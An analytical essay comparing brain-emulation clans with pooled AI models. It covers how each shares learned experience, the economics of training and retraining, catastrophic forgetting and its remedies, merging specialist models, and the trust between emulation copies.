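These experiments suggest that notes can provide most of the early gain when the missing knowledge is a fact or a procedure, such as where to save a report. Notes seem to provide much less of it when the skill consists of many faint patterns or depends on judgment. A developer can use both methods, as *Position* (2026) recommends, by first recording experience in notes for immediate use and then gradually training it into the weights.

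### Notes between emulations

Emulated lawyers could write notes for each other too, as human colleagues do. If each of the 1,000 lawyers wrote a 500-word page about her year, the file would have 500,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one lawyer could read it in about 33 hours, instead of listening to 999 hours of talks. With a good search tool, she would read only the pages she needed. A clan could also score entries, delete bad ones and test new procedures before recommending them. Even a spur could leave a page when her task ended, so that some of what she had learned would survive.

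When models learn only through notes, their remaining advantages over emulations are therefore faster, cheaper reading and a shared style of thought. If all 1,000 lawyers in the clan read the whole file, they would spend about 17 lawyer-years in total. The shared style may not matter much, because clan members also think alike and the 34 models in Kim and colleagues' experiment could use one another's records despite having different weights.

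Emulations would have an advantage of their own, because they would retain what they learn from reading. After the shipping lawyer has read the hospital lawyer's page and used its advice a few times, she may not need the page again, whereas an instance would have to read it every time. She also keeps everything she learned in her own year but couldn't put into words. For instances to share that kind of skill, a developer would probably have to train it into their weights.

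## What pooling does to the cost of training

Training a skill into a model's weights costs money, so a developer will do it only if enough copies use the result. A clan of emulations can also share the cost of training by training one member and then copying her, so 1,000 lawyers cost no more to train than one. But the clan can't combine what the copies learn afterward.

### One training, many workers

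Suppose training one emulation costs T, and the clan then makes N copies who each work for H hours. To recover the cost, the clan has to add this amount to the price of each hour:

T / (N × H)

Suppose running an emulated lawyer costs $1 an hour and her training takes a year of 2,000 hours, with no other expenses. T is then $2,000. If she works alone for one year, her training adds $1 to the cost of each hour, which doubles it. If 1,000 copies of her each work for a year, the training adds a tenth of a cent per hour.

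A clan that sells trained labor would have to charge more than the cost of running an em to recover the training cost T, as with the software in Hanson's 1994 comparison. If every copy were free to make more copies, competition could push the price down until no one recovered T. Hanson therefore thought some clans might decide centrally how many copies to make.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects wages to be low in any case, with almost all falling to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. A clan could easily recover a training cost of a tenth of a cent an hour from such wages, but training for rare specialties would be harder to pay for. If the world needed only ten hours of some kind of legal work, the same year of training would add $200 to the cost of each hour.

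Cheap copying also makes it worth training more candidates than the clan needs. Hanson expects ems to want productivity to vary little among workers but a lot among trainees, because the clan can copy the best trainee. Suppose the clan trains 100 copies of the lawyer in different ways, and their productivity follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10%. The best of them will typically be about 25% more productive than the average. Training all 100 costs $200,000. Spread over 1,000 copies who each work for a year, that is ten cents an hour, and the clan gets about 25 cents' worth of extra work per hour. If only one copy worked for the year, the same training would add $100 an hour to its cost. The clan must also be able to tell the best trainee from one who was lucky on the day of the test.

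Shulman imagines this on a far larger scale. Thousands or millions of copies would each try a different way of learning, and the best performers would become the template for the next generation. Some of the teaching methods they found would work only for copies of the same person, but others might also work for unrelated emulations.

### Spurs and saved states

A trained em still has to rest, and her employer pays for her hardware while she does. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). If the hardware costs as much to run during rest as during work, the employer pays for two hours to get one hour's work, or for three hours if the working day is eight hours. With a spur, the clan pays only for the work. That probably explains much of Hanson's estimate that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. In exchange, the clan gives up whatever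 the spurs would have learned from their tasks.

Shulman's plan saves labor in a similar way. People's productivity varies a great deal with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so he proposes saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when she works best. Whenever a short task arrives, the clan starts a copy from that saved state and deletes her when she has finished. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. Part of that gain comes from avoiding sleep, which Hanson's factor of two or three already includes, so multiplying the two estimates would count that part twice.

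Some tasks need preparation that takes longer than the peak lasts. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the emulation has learned what she needs. Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to read the file on a lawsuit, and her client has 50 questions that each take an hour to answer. If 50 spurs each read the file first, the work takes 550 hours in total. If one lawyer reads it and the clan makes 50 spurs from a snapshot of her, it takes 60. All 50 answers also come from someone who has just read the file, which wouldn't be true if one lawyer answered the questions over a week.

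Language models get most of this by default. Each new conversation starts without fatigue from the last one, and reusing the stored calculations for a long document is much like copying the lawyer who has read the file.

### The price of forgetting

To compare a spur's savings with what she fails to learn, one needs to know how much experience is worth. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the time a task takes by 20%. Set the time after one year of training at 100%. After E years of training and work together, the time is

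0.8^(log₂ E), which equals E^(−0.322)

log₂ E is the number of times experience has doubled. After one year of training and one of work, E is 2 and the lawyer needs 80% of the starting time. With four years of total experience she needs 64%, and with eight about 51%. The 20% figure is only for illustration, and the curve holds only if a year of work teaches as much as a year of training and the tasks stay the same.

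A lawyer who keeps working costs two or three times as much per hour as a spur, so she has to finish a task in half or a third of the time to match a spur's cost per task. On this curve, she reaches half her starting time after 8.6 years of total experience, or 7.6 years of work, and a third after about 29 years of work. Until she is fast enough, spurs copied from a newly trained lawyer do each task more cheaply.

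The clan can have both, however, by keeping one lawyer working for eight years and then making its spurs from her. Each spur then takes half the time and still needs no rest. The cost of those eight years is small per spur if the clan makes thousands of them. This fits Hanson's picture of an economy in which most ems are short-lived copies, yet most are also near a peak age of 50 or more. The clan still loses the variety of what its spurs encounter, because the lawyer they came from has seen only her own cases.

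### How long a mind is worth training

The lawyer can't keep improving forever if minds become less flexible with age. In 1994 Hanson thought uploads might go crazy or become less able to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. His later estimates are lower. In an interview with Future Thinkers, he put the limit at a century or two.

Hanson compares aging brains with old software, and in *Why Does Software Rot?* he finds the same pattern in product designs, species and single cells. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that the open-source software running the internet, such as the Apache web server, is a counterexample. Neither the pattern nor the counterexample is enough to estimate how many useful years an emulated lawyer would have.

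A shorter career hardly changes T / (N × H), because the clan can make up for a smaller H with a larger N. Age matters more for how much one mind can learn before the clan copies it. On the illustrative curve, a lawyer with a century of experience needs 23% of the time she needed at the start. If she has to retire then, no member of the clan will do better.

At a thousand times human speed, that century would take about five weeks of ordinary time. Hanson's best guess is that the em economy would double about every month, and that jobs would change on roughly the same timescale. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that ems would run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling, so that their early training stayed useful. The clan would therefore have only weeks of ordinary time to earn back T, although its members would experience those weeks as a lifetime.

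If a lawyer becomes too inflexible to learn a new field, the clan can return to a backup from when she was younger. But the younger lawyer knows nothing of what came later, and she has to live through any training she needs. Hanson thought investments in training might therefore be limited to backups below some critical age. Models may have a milder version of this problem, since Hanson points out in another post, *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, that machine-learning systems trained in one domain are usually harder to train in a very different one. But a developer can retrain an old checkpoint on all the saved records, as Physical Intelligence did with its robots at the start of each round.

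### A thousand years of experience

Suppose that 1,000 instances of a model work for a year and their developer pools the records. To use the same curve, assume that the model starts at 100% after training worth one lawyer-year, that the curve continues far beyond any human career, and that the model learns as much from a record as a lawyer would from doing the work. The last two assumptions favor pooling.

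Much of what 1,000 instances do will be repetition. If they all draft the same lease, the pool gains one lease's worth of experience. Let s be the share of their combined experience that is new. After retraining, the model has

E = 1 + (N × s)

years of experience. If all of it is new, E is 1,001, which is 9.97 doublings, and 0.8 multiplied by itself 9.97 times is about 0.11. The table also includes a flatter curve, on which each doubling saves only 10%.

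| Share of experience that is new | E, in years | Doublings | Time per task, 20% curve | Time per task, 10% curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,001 | 9.97 | 11% | 35% |
| One tenth | 101 | 6.66 | 23% | 50% |
| One hundredth | 11 | 3.46 | 46% | 69% |
| One thousandth | 2 | 1 | 80% | 90% |

In the bottom row, every instance has had the same year of experience, so the pooled model does only as well as each emulated lawyer on her own. In the top row, where all the experience is new, it finishes tasks about seven times as fast as she does. Most real work probably lies between the two. When only a hundredth of the experience is new, each task takes more than four times as long as when all of it is.

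The emulations can also do better than 80%. A clan that copies a lawyer with a century of experience reaches 23%, which matches a pool in which a tenth of the experience is new and is twice as fast as a pool in which only a hundredth is new. The 23% is optimistic, because her century would contain repetition too. Still, a clan that can run one mind very fast loses less from being unable to merge than a comparison of single years implies.

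The model may also learn less from a record than a lawyer would from the work. If a tenth of the experience is new and the model retains a tenth of that, it belongs in the row for one hundredth. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose central AI sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn, including all their tacit knowledge. That would put the company as high in the table as the variety of its work allowed. Patel says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. Current methods preserve much less. The merged specialists lost most of their skill with tools, and a model that combined 100 written lessons at once dropped the exact rounding rules.

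### When retraining pays

Collecting the records, retraining and testing the result have a cost, R. Pooling pays if the work it saves before the next retraining is worth more than that:

N × W × c × (old time − new time) > R

W is the number of hours of work each copy has to do, measured at the starting speed, and c is the cost of running a copy for an hour. Suppose that W is 2,000 hours in the coming year for each of 1,000 copies, c is $1, and 1% of the pooled experience is new. The time per task then falls to 46% of what it was, so retraining saves 1,000 × 2,000 × $1 × 0.54, or $1.08 million, and is worthwhile if its cost, R, is lower than that.

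A company with ten instances gains much less. Even if half of their experience is new, E is only 6 and the time per task falls to 56%. The saving is about $8,800, less than a hundredth of the larger developer's, because fewer copies benefit and they have less experience to learn from.

Waiting until the end of the year wastes some of the gain, since the instances could have used the early lessons in the spring. But each extra retraining costs R again. Suppose the 1,000 instances supply ten years' worth of new experience evenly through the year, and their work would cost $2 million if the model never improved. These are the totals for the first year:

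| Retraining during the year | Cost of the work | Total if R is $10,000 | Total if R is $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Once, after six months | $1.56 million | $1.57 million | $1.66 million |
| Every three months (3 times) | $1.37 million | $1.40 million | $1.67 million |
| Every month (11 times) | $1.25 million | $1.36 million | $2.35 million |
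| Every week (51 times) | $1.21 million | $1.72 million | $6.31 million |

Monthly retraining is the cheapest of these schedules when R is $10,000. When R is $100,000, retraining once costs slightly less than retraining three times, and monthly retraining costs more than never retraining.

A rule of thumb gives the best interval without a table. If the developer retrains at regular intervals, a lesson waits on average for half an interval before anyone can use it. Balancing the cost of that delay against R gives

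best interval in years ≈ √(2R / (V × v))

where V is the yearly cost of the work at the starting speed and v is the amount by which a year's new experience would cut the time per task. With V at $2 million, v at 0.54 and R at $100,000, the best interval is about five months. If all the instances had the same experiences, v would be only 0.2 and the interval would be eight and a half months. With 100,000 instances instead of 1,000 and no more new experience than before, V is a hundred times larger and the best interval is about 16 days.

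The interval between retrainings should also lengthen as the model improves. In the second year, another ten years of experience would cut the time per task from 46% to 38%. That is less than a sixth of the first year's improvement, so the interval should be about two and a half times as long.

By this rule, Composer's five-hour cycle makes sense if a great many people use the tool and each update is cheap. The rule doesn't account for noise, though. Very frequent updates leave little data for each one, and the phone-packing robots did worse when they received new weights every 100 training steps than every 500. Some developers instead wait to use their records until they train an entirely new model. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little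 economic sense. A lesson learned just after such a run begins may go unused until the next one.

### What pizza stores and shipyards learned

Economists have measured how experience lowers costs in workplaces and how much of that experience passes from one workplace to another. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores were franchises of the same corporation but had ten different owners. The cost of making a pizza fell significantly as stores gained experience. Stores learned from others with the same owner but not from those with different owners.

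So even when workplaces do nearly identical work, someone has to carry experience between them, and an owner with several stores has a reason to. The developer of a shared model is in a similar position with all its clients, if they let it use their records. If the shipping company and the hospital each keep their records private, they are more like two stores with different owners.

The stores' knowledge also faded quickly. A model with fixed weights wouldn't have this problem if the cause was experienced workers leaving, but it would go out of date in the same way if the cause was changing customers and prices. If a pool gains ten new years of experience every year while half of what it already holds becomes useless, its stock just after each retraining approaches 20 years (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on), and the time per task levels off at about 38%. The developer then has to keep retraining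 to hold it at that level.

Researchers disagree about how fast organizations forget, even in one of the best-known cases, the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007) used primary records from the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, perhaps none.

The same yards show how learning curves in general can mislead. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) found that the impressive rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, was strongly associated with more equipment per worker and with lower quality, measured by a ship's chance of developing fractures serious enough to threaten the crew. Anyone who fitted a curve to output alone would have attributed the whole rise to experience. A developer whose model drafted contracts faster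 every month could make the same mistake if the drafts were also getting worse, or if the developer had moved the model to faster chips.

In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, a detailed study of a car assembly plant, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) found that workers were an important channel for learning but didn't retain most of the knowledge themselves. The researchers considered this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. An employer of emulations could presumably do the same by putting lessons into its forms, checklists and software. Some of the experience of 1,000 lawyers would then reach all of them without any merging, and after her year of work, each would need less than 80% of the starting time.

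### What more experience buys a model

No developer has published a learning curve for the records of a widely used language model. The closest evidence comes from the phone-packing robots. A model trained on the experience of 16 robots failed 16 times in 120 attempts. A model trained on the experience of 96 robots, which collected about six times as much data, failed twice. Six times the data is about 2.6 doublings, so if failures had fallen by 20% per doubling, the second model would have failed nine times.

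The improvement was smaller when measured by attempts per packed phone, which fell from an average of 1.15 with the first model to 1.02 with the second. That is a saving of about 12%, while the curve predicts 44%. But the drop from 16 failures to two may matter far more than the saved attempts if somebody has to reset the scene after each failure. Small pools didn't fit the curve at all, since training on data from only eight robots made the model worse.

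Extra data can also bring almost no improvement, as when the DiLoCo experiments went from eight copies to 64. But the number of training steps stayed the same, so that result may reflect the effects of averaging more than the value of the text.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, approach the question through computing power instead of experience. They assume that twice the computing for running a model gives twice the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. They also assume that a developer can replace some of that computing with extra training and still get the same output. Together these imply that

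output is proportional to (computing for running) × (computing for training)^c

Their earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer who doubles both kinds of computing gets four times the output, because there are twice as many copies and each is twice as efficient.

On the illustrative curve, output per hour rises with experience to the power of only 0.32. This exponent and a c of 1 measure different things, because extra training computing can go into a larger model or more ordinary text as well as records of use. But they lead to very different budgets. For a fixed total, the formula reaches its maximum when a share c / (1 + c) goes to training, which is half if c is 1 but only about a quarter if c is 0.32.

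According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. That total doesn't separate training from serving customers. If a model cost $1 billion to train and its instances worked a total of ten billion hours, T / (N × H) would be ten cents an hour.

Emulations would get the extra copies as cheaply as models do, but they couldn't use extra hardware for training in the same way. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of processors, while one instance needs only a few dozen to run. An emulated lawyer learns on the hardware that runs her. With more hardware, she could go through her training faster, or her clan could train more candidates and choose among them, but no candidate could absorb another's experience.

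Models, too, reach a point on any given task beyond which more training makes no useful difference. Developers can usually trade compute for training against compute for running the model over a range of only a few orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu also assume constant prices, which is unrealistic if AI output grows very fast, because a thousand times as many well-drafted leases would each be worth much less.

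## One generalist or many specialists

A clan that makes all its spurs from one lawyer, as Shulman proposed, gives up specialization. Hanson objected in 2011, in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, that copies who adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge, and that the copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best copy for that task. Suppose the shipping lawyer scores 100 on shipping contracts and 50 on hospital contracts, while the hospital lawyer scores the reverse. A third copy, who divided her year between the two, scores 80 on both. She is the best choice if the clan can use only one copy, because the specialists average 75, but a clan that keeps both specialists and sends each the right work scores 100 on both kinds of contract.

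But specialists cost more to train. Hanson added that training would have a natural efficient scale, with copies of one intensely trained em doing a range of tasks. The more work there is, the narrower that range can be. Suppose an extra year of training in hospital law costs $2,000 and makes a lawyer 10% more productive. If 100 copies each work 2,000 hours at $1 an hour, the training adds $20,000 worth of work. With five copies it adds only $1,000, so the clan would do better to send the hospital a general contract lawyer.

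Half of Hanson's argument doesn't apply to models, because developers can merge them or train one model on records from all the copies. The other half might still apply, because one set of weights could be worse at each job than a specialist, especially if training for one job damages the ability to do another.

### How a network forgets

Suppose a tiny network gives each contract a risk score, which should be 1 for shipping contracts and 0 for hospital contracts. It calculates the shipping score as a + b and the hospital score as a + c. After training on shipping contracts, a is 1 and the other two weights are 0. The shipping score is correct, but the hospital score is 1 instead of 0 because both scores use a.

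The developer then trains the network on hospital contracts alone. Lowering a reduces the error just as fast as lowering c, so gradient descent lowers both until a is 0.5 and c is −0.5. The hospital score is now correctly 0, but the shipping score has fallen to 0.5. The measured error didn't include this damage because the training data contained no shipping contracts.

The network could have learned both lessons, because with a at 1 and c at −1, both scores would be correct. Training on both kinds of contract together would find a solution like this. Mixing old examples with new ones, called replay, is the most direct remedy for forgetting. But Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, point out that a model has to rehearse more and more material as its experience grows. The developer may also have deleted the old records or never had the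 right to keep them.

### Three ways to forget less

Changing only c would also have protected the shipping score. Lin and colleagues tried something similar with a model of 1.3 billion weights, replacing part of one layer with a memory of a million slots, of which the model reads only a few for each token. While teaching it 1,000 facts, they updated only 500 slots per batch, choosing those the model read most heavily for the new text compared with ordinary text. The model's score on a separate test of general knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they fine-tuned all the weights of an ordinary model. Updating every slot the model read for the new text still caused severe forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memories to models that had already finished their initial training, and again found little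 forgetting.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers) or reinforcement learning. Both methods could reach similar skill at the new task, but reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them.

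Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does, because it strengthens answers the model sometimes gives anyway. They checked this with a small network that was shown a digit and had to name any digit that was also even or also odd. How much the network forgot depended on how far its answers had moved from its original ones, whichever method had moved them. When the researchers worked out the correct answers closest to the original ones and used those for supervised training, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. For pooling, this suggests that a model can learn more safely from its own successful work than from drafts written in somebody else's style.

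Self-distillation applies the same idea when there are examples to learn from but no scores. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, let a copy of the model read a worked example and then correct the model's own attempts. The model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones, whereas with supervised training it lost each skill once training on the next began. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions correctly, compared with 80% after supervised training on questions and answers, and 9% after training on the articles.

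Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computing as supervised training and four times as long. It did worse than supervised training on a model with 3 billion weights, which wasn't good enough at learning from examples in its context. Larger models still lost some of their older abilities.

### Harder tests of the remedies

Later experiments showed more forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on five recent sets of image problems, one after another, ranging from medical questions to navigation and financial charts. They then gave it 11 other tests, on which it had averaged 59.5% before the training. GRPO and GSPO are common forms of reinforcement learning, and CPO is the researchers' own.

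| Training method | Average just after learning each task | Average on the same tasks at the end | Average on 11 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but it caused a lot. Developers often add a penalty to keep the model's answers close to its earlier ones, but they measure closeness on the new task, while the forgetting happens on the old tasks. CPO instead discourages further changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks. When the researchers protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, the final average was only 56.2%, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

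Self-distillation also worked poorly over long sequences of subjects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, used a close relative of the method to teach a model mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. Its mathematics score rose from 32.7% to 56.4% but fell to 34.4% by the end, and its tool-use score finished at 9.9%. A version that kept updating the teacher collapsed after the third subject. A model trained with GRPO learned the early subjects less well but finished above the original model in every category.

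In separate runs that each trained on one subject, self-distillation hurt performance most on subjects partly similar to the training subject. Performance mostly improved on subjects that were very similar or very different. If legal work follows the same pattern, learning hospital contracts might interfere more with shipping contracts, which use many of the same phrases for other purposes, than with an unrelated subject like cooking.

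GRPO did well in one of these studies and badly in the other, perhaps because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that were unlike one another and unfamiliar to the model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, also found that forgetting under reinforcement learning rises sharply when tasks differ a lot. Adjusting the size of each update to the risk of forgetting removed about 80% of the forgetting their baseline method caused.

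### Is forgetting curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with him and his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton would give every weight its own step size and have the network learn those sizes. In the risk-score example, a tiny step size for a and a large one for c would leave a near 1 and move c close to −1. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it learns.

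Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build such a system, and Sutton hopes to do it within a couple of years. Javed doesn't think developers could apply these algorithms to an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. CPO gives their idea some support, since it also lets some weights move more freely than others, and it works on existing models. But it has been tested on only five tasks in a row, and a deployed model might need thousands of updates. Reinforcement learning and self-distillation also looked much safer before researchers tried them on harder sequences.

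Even with a complete cure, Sutton and Javed expect a single design but many minds, each learning from its own experience, because the world contains far more than any one system can learn. Javed also objects to the way Cursor pools its users' reactions. He wants to teach his own version of a model something specific, without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. Versions taught separately in this way would diverge, as copies of a brain emulation do.

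### Shared weights with separate parts

A developer can keep some of what a model learns separate without running entirely separate models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the shared weights alone. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), takes a table of shared weights W and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

W + B × A

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The developer could load one adapter for the shipping company and another for the hospital, and removing an adapter would restore the shared model exactly.

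An adapter can still interfere with other abilities while it is attached. When Lin and colleagues used LoRA to teach a model their 1,000 facts, its score on the general-knowledge test fell by 71%. They also note that adapters have little room for new knowledge. Adapters may work better for skills. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models could learn one task after another with little forgetting when training combined LoRA, reinforcement learning and a large pretrained model. Removing any one of the three brought the forgetting back.

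Using separate adapters also divides up the training data. The hospital's copy doesn't benefit from the shipping company's year of experience unless the developer also trains the shared weights on it. Each adapter is a correction to particular weights, so after updating the shared model, the developer has to test every adapter again and perhaps retrain it.

A mixture of experts is a single model in which some layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. All the experts usually train together on the same pool of data, so they are parts of one generalist and needn't correspond to professions such as law or medicine.

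*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model whose experts have separate owners. Each owner starts from the same public checkpoint and trains an expert on data it doesn't share, and the developer then joins the experts into one model. In an experiment with public data and seven simulated private collections, the joined model had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active at a time. An owner can later withdraw its expert. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that FlexOlmo's router starts from an average of numerical summaries of each owner's private data, which can still reveal something about that data, and proposes blending in public text to make the average less revealing.

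### Specialists that become one model

Many developers now train specialists separately but release a single generalist. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that averaging the weights of its expert models lowered scores by a mean of 1.8%. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's, but programming scores fell more than those for other skills. The model has 111 billion weights, far more than the small models in which a merged tool-use specialist lost most of its skill.

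More recent models often use distillation instead, with each specialist correcting the student in its own subject. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialists this way, *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) twelve. The KAT-Coder report says that merging weights often causes a "see-saw effect", in which one subject improves and another gets worse.

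In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, measured what each of six specialists lost. The specialists had moved far from their shared starting model.

| Skill | Starting model | Specialist | Average of the weights | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| Interpreting images and video | 59.3 | 61.6 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
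| Business tasks using tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Understanding the business | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 74.4 | 78.9 |
| Reasoning in the company's field | 64.5 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 68.8 |

Averaging the weights produced a model that was worse than the starting model at general reasoning and at business tasks using tools. Distillation brought every skill to within a point of the specialist's score, and one skill exceeded it. The student began as the average of all the models and practiced on questions that a specialist could answer but the starting model couldn't. A frozen copy of the average also acted as a teacher, to keep the student from drifting. The main stage of training recovered 91% of the specialists' gains with that copy and 61% without it.

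A short second stage focused on general reasoning raised this to 97%, but two other skills each lost nearly a point, so a small trade-off between skills remained. How a specialist was trained may also affect how much of its skill survives. In a test with five subjects, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) found that distillation easily recovered the skill of a finance specialist trained by reinforcement learning, but had trouble with tool-use and medical specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning. This fits the finding that supervised training moves a model further from where it started.

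So Hanson's argument is much weaker for models than for emulations. A generalist can nearly match six specialists at once, at least when they all descend from one checkpoint and the developer can afford the extra training. But none of these mergers involved close to 1,000 specialists.

### Specialists compared with larger general models

Hanson compared copies of equal ability, but a client can usually choose between a small specialized model and a larger general one. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) made the closest current comparison in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*. At T-Tech, they adapted a model with 32 billion weights to handle requests, most of them in Russian, from more than 200 internal applications. They trained three experts, for general requests, following instructions and using tools, and merged them. They also trained a version without the company's own data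 and compared both models with a general model about seven times as large.

| Test | Adapted model | Adapted without company data | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own requests | 69.6 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Tool use in Russian | 66.0 | 66.8 | 64.4 |
| Difficult general requests in Russian | 93.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Long conversations in Russian | 34.1 | 34.8 | 46.2 |
| Searching the company's documents | 55.7 | 54.6 | 66.9 |

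The specialized model beat the larger general model on the company's everyday requests and cost about a third as much per token to run. But most of its advantage over the original model, which scored 59.5 on those requests, came from training that any company could have used. The company's own data added less than three points. The larger model was better at long conversations and even at searching the company's documents, where it could read the local facts and needed general skill to use them. The larger model dates from July 2025, so the comparison doesn't show that a small specialist would beat a leading general model now.

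T-Tech's merged model scored 69.6 on the company's requests, slightly below the general expert's 70.7. When the researchers instead trained one model on all three goals at once, the goals interfered with one another, and the score for tool use in Russian fell to 60.9. Joint training could nearly match the merged model, but only with a different starting point and 1.7 times the training budget. For T-Tech, specialists were therefore mainly a way to make a generalist on a smaller training budget.

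Kuaishou's results also suggest that broad training within a company can matter more than further specialization. On reasoning in the company's field, the public model Kuaishou started from scored 39.4, the company's shared model 64.5 and the specialist 69.6, so about five-sixths of the improvement came before the specialist training.

### What to pool and what to keep apart

Dwarkesh Patel expects AI workers to specialize in skills and tacit knowledge but to share most facts. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, he argues that complex skills take up many weights, while facts take up very few. A model with only 7 billion weights already holds more knowledge of both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert. An AI plumber with a trillion weights could therefore use less than 1% of them to store most known facts, including the particle physics it doesn't need for its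 job.

His argument about storage is convincing, but it doesn't show that facts are easy to teach. In the experiment with natural disasters, the model learned very little from training on the articles, but it answered 91% of the questions when given the right article to read. For a fact that changes often or matters to only one client, a searchable file will usually be better than a change to the weights. Patel's point about skills is less convincing. The distilled generalists show that one model can hold several specialties with little loss, and a mixture of experts can hold many skills while using only some of its weights at a time. It still needs enough memory for all its weights, so a small specialist may be justified for a narrow job that a company does in very large volume.

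Pooling suits skills that are useful in many workplaces, such as reasoning, drafting, using tools and recognizing a clause that often causes disputes. More records make what is learned more reliable, and every client benefits. Pooling also suits learning about rare events that are much the same everywhere. A single hospital may not see a particular kind of fraud often enough to learn the warning signs, but a thousand hospitals together might.

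Knowledge that is true in only one workplace should stay separate unless the context makes clear where it applies. A note is enough for a simple rule, such as when a delivery counts as late. A habit that is hard to put into words, such as the tone a company prefers in negotiations, may need an adapter, which the company can train only if it has enough examples.

Confidential knowledge should stay separate even when pooling it would improve the model. The finance director's lowest acceptable price shouldn't be in the shared weights, because it might be very useful to an instance that represents a supplier. If the price is kept in the company's own notes or in an adapter that only its instances use, the company can delete the file when it leaves.

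An emulated lawyer keeps her client's practices apart from other clients' without any special arrangement, and she can keep its secrets too.

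## Clan loyalty, value drift and shared faults

Suppose an emulated lawyer is copied, and one copy works for a shipping company while the other works for a hospital. The shipping company's lawyer must keep her client's secrets from the hospital's lawyer, even though the two have the same memories up to the copying. Her duty to her client can therefore conflict with her loyalty to her clan, the group of all copies of the same person. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson predicts that clan loyalty will be strong and that emulations will trust their clans more than people now trust their families or even their identical twins.

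### Why ems would trust their clans

Copies who separated recently can predict each other well. The shipping lawyer knows how the hospital lawyer would react to a bribe or an insult, because she remembers how she reacted herself. Outsiders can also predict how one copy will behave from how others have behaved. A bank that has lent to 500 copies of the lawyer and been repaid knows a good deal about the next one who applies.

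A clan is therefore a convenient unit for any arrangement that depends on trust. Hanson expects clans to raise money, bargain over wages, buy goods and take part in politics as groups, and to be liable for what their members do. Liability gives a clan reason to watch its members. If one of the 1,000 lawyers steals from a client and the clan has to repay the money, the other 999 share the cost, and their own clients start to worry about them. *Help Me Imagine*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, similarly suggests that if a few copies of someone ran away from home, every copy of that person's spouse might fear that their own partner would be next.

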